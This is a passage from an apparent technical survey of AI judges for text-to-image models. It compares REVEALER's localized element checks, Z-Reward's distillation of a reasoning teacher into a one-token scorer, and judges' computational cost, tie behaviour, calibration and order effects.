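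The best version of REVEALER, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, judged 85.5% of elements correctly on EvalMuse-40K. Gemini 3 Pro, a proprietary model, reached 81.3% by answering generated questions, and VQAScore reached 65.5%. REVEALER had an advantage on this test because it had trained on other pictures from the same collection, but it also beat Gemini 3 Pro on RichHF, which it hadn't trained on, by 86.5% to 80.8%. VQAScore was much closer on GenAI-Bench, with 84.1% to REVEALER's 87.4%, so the benefit of the longer procedure depends heavily on the test.

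Shi and colleagues studied wrong boxes by drawing correct ones by hand for a sample of 2,000 pictures. They measured the overlap between two boxes as the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover.

| REVEALER's box | Share of cases | Explanation contains a hallucination | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 0.5 | 80.5% | 8.4% | 89.6% |
| Overlap below 0.5 | 8.1% | 46.2% | 76.3% |
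| No box | 12.4% | 14.7% | 81.2% |

When the box is in the wrong place, nearly half of the explanations describe something that isn't there. Shi and colleagues conclude that wrong boxes mislead the reasoning. That is plausible, but elements that are hard to locate are probably also hard to judge, so some of the 13-point gap in accuracy would remain even with a perfect box.

Wrong boxes are also too rare to account for most mistakes. According to these figures, about two thirds of wrong verdicts come with an accurate box, meaning the judge looked at the right place and drew the wrong conclusion. If the judge did as well on badly located elements as on the others with boxes, overall accuracy would rise by only about 1 point.

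Leaving out uncertain boxes helps with elements that have no clear location. When Shi and colleagues made Grounding DINO omit more uncertain boxes, the share of abstract elements with no box rose from 12.4% to 53.0%. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 84.7% on abstract elements and from 86.3% to 87.2% on concrete ones.

Whether the boxes help also depends on training. Before reinforcement learning, adding them to the written explanations lowered accuracy on EvalMuse-40K from 77.9% to 72.1%. In the reinforcement learning stage, including them raised accuracy from 80.1% to 85.5%.

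### Reasoning during training, scoring without it

Z-Reward, by Jin and colleagues, uses a judge that writes out its reasoning to train a fast scorer that gives only a score. Joint reward modeling also uses written reasoning to improve a fast scorer, but Z-Reward trains its scorer to match the judge's scores without having to reproduce the text.

People rated pictures from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for their match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The teacher, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, writes its reasoning about one of these dimensions and then assigns a probability to each possible score. Its final score is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

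μ = Σ_s s × q(s)

Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, preserves differences that a single written rating would hide. Suppose the teacher gives one picture a 10% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and gives another picture chances of 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.2 and 3.8.

Training rewards the teacher when its average for a picture is close to the human rating, and when the gap between its averages for two pictures is close to the gap between their human ratings. If people rated the pictures 4 and 3 and the teacher's averages are 4.5 and 2.5, the order is right but the gap is too wide, at 2 instead of 1. Extra loss terms train the probabilities and the gaps directly.

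The student has 9 billion parameters and sees the same picture and prompt, but doesn't write any reasoning. It learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimising

loss = Σ_s q_teacher(s) × log(q_teacher(s) / q_student(s))

The loss is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives the first set of probabilities above and the student gives the second, the loss is 0.22, although both would write a 4.

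| Model | Preference accuracy | Correlation with human ratings | Words or word pieces written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, with reasoning | 89.6% | 0.76 | – |
| 27B, trained on ratings without reasoning | 81.4% | 0.65 | – |
| 9B student | 88.6% | 0.74 | 1 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher, with reasoning | 84.0% | 0.63 | about 750 |
| 9B, trained on ratings without reasoning | 74.6% | 0.53 | 1 |

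The student comes within a point of its teacher and does 4.6 points better than a model the same size that reasons before every score. When Jin and colleagues instead had a 9B model write its own reasoning and used the teacher to correct it word by word, accuracy was 83.1%. A model that scores in a single step therefore seems able to get most of the benefit of reasoning if it has good scores to learn from.

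It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the teacher's reasoning and how much from its size. Training a student on the scores of a 27B model that doesn't reason would help separate the two. The test set is also Jin and colleagues' own. These figures don't separate counts and relations from other details, so a student that agrees with people 88.6% of the time could still give both tree pictures the same score.

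Jin and colleagues also trained an image generator on the student's scores. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators preferred the new generator to the old one by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. The scores for realism and aesthetics rose faster at first than those for matching the prompt and for physical plausibility, so visual polish was apparently easier for the generator to learn, even though matching the prompt had its own score.

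### Cost, ties, calibration and order

The amount of computation a judge needs matters most in reinforcement learning, because every training step needs many scores. Huang and colleagues used 32 prompts per step with 14 pictures each, or 448 pictures. A scorer that writes one token (a word or part of a word) per picture would write 448 tokens, and a judge that writes 750 per picture would write 336,000. DVReward would need 4,480 short answers if it asked ten questions per prompt. Huang and colleagues run these requests in parallel with the rest of training, which makes the waiting time negligible but doesn't remove the computation.

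| Judge | Work for one picture | When two pictures tie |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | One yes-or-no question | Both probabilities are practically 0 or 1 |
| UnifiedReward | One written rating | Both get the same whole number |
| DVReward | One yes-or-no question per requirement | Rarely |
| SpatialReward | Several detectors, then reasoning about each relation | Both get the same score for every relation |
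| REVEALER | A box, an explanation and a score per element | Both get the same written scores |
| Z-Reward student | One token per dimension | Rarely |

Su and colleagues' selection experiments, which drew random subsets from 50 candidate pictures, show that ties can affect which picture a judge chooses. When the subset contains all 50, a judge without ties must choose the same picture every time. With all 50 pictures from FLUX.1-Schnell, UnifiedReward's accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so right and wrong pictures must have shared its top rating for some prompts. VQAScore's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, perhaps because several pictures had a "Yes" probability practically equal to 1.

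Ties seem to do limited harm in selection. UnifiedReward's choices from the 50 FLUX.1-Schnell pictures were right 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 75.5% for HPSv3. In reinforcement learning, a tie provides no direction for training, as with the detector that gave the same score to most of Hong and colleagues' clean and defective pictures. Jin and colleagues found that training their judge on weighted averages instead of written ratings improved its accuracy, since averages rarely tie.

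A judge can get better at ranking pictures without its scores matching human ratings more closely. Jin and colleagues trained a 9B model with the RewardDance method and compared it with one trained directly on ratings. The RewardDance model had higher preference accuracy (78.2% versus 74.6%) but a slightly lower correlation with human ratings (0.52 versus 0.53). A close match with human ratings matters little for choosing the best of 50 pictures, but it matters more for a developer who wants to discard every picture that scores below 3.

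When a judge looks at two pictures together, its verdict can also depend on which picture comes first. Scoring each picture alone rules this out. Su and colleagues tested every judge that way, so their results avoid the effect of order but don't show how strong it is. A developer can check for it by running each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties. Judging every pair of 50 candidates this way takes 2,450 comparisons, whereas a pointwise judge needs 50 scores.
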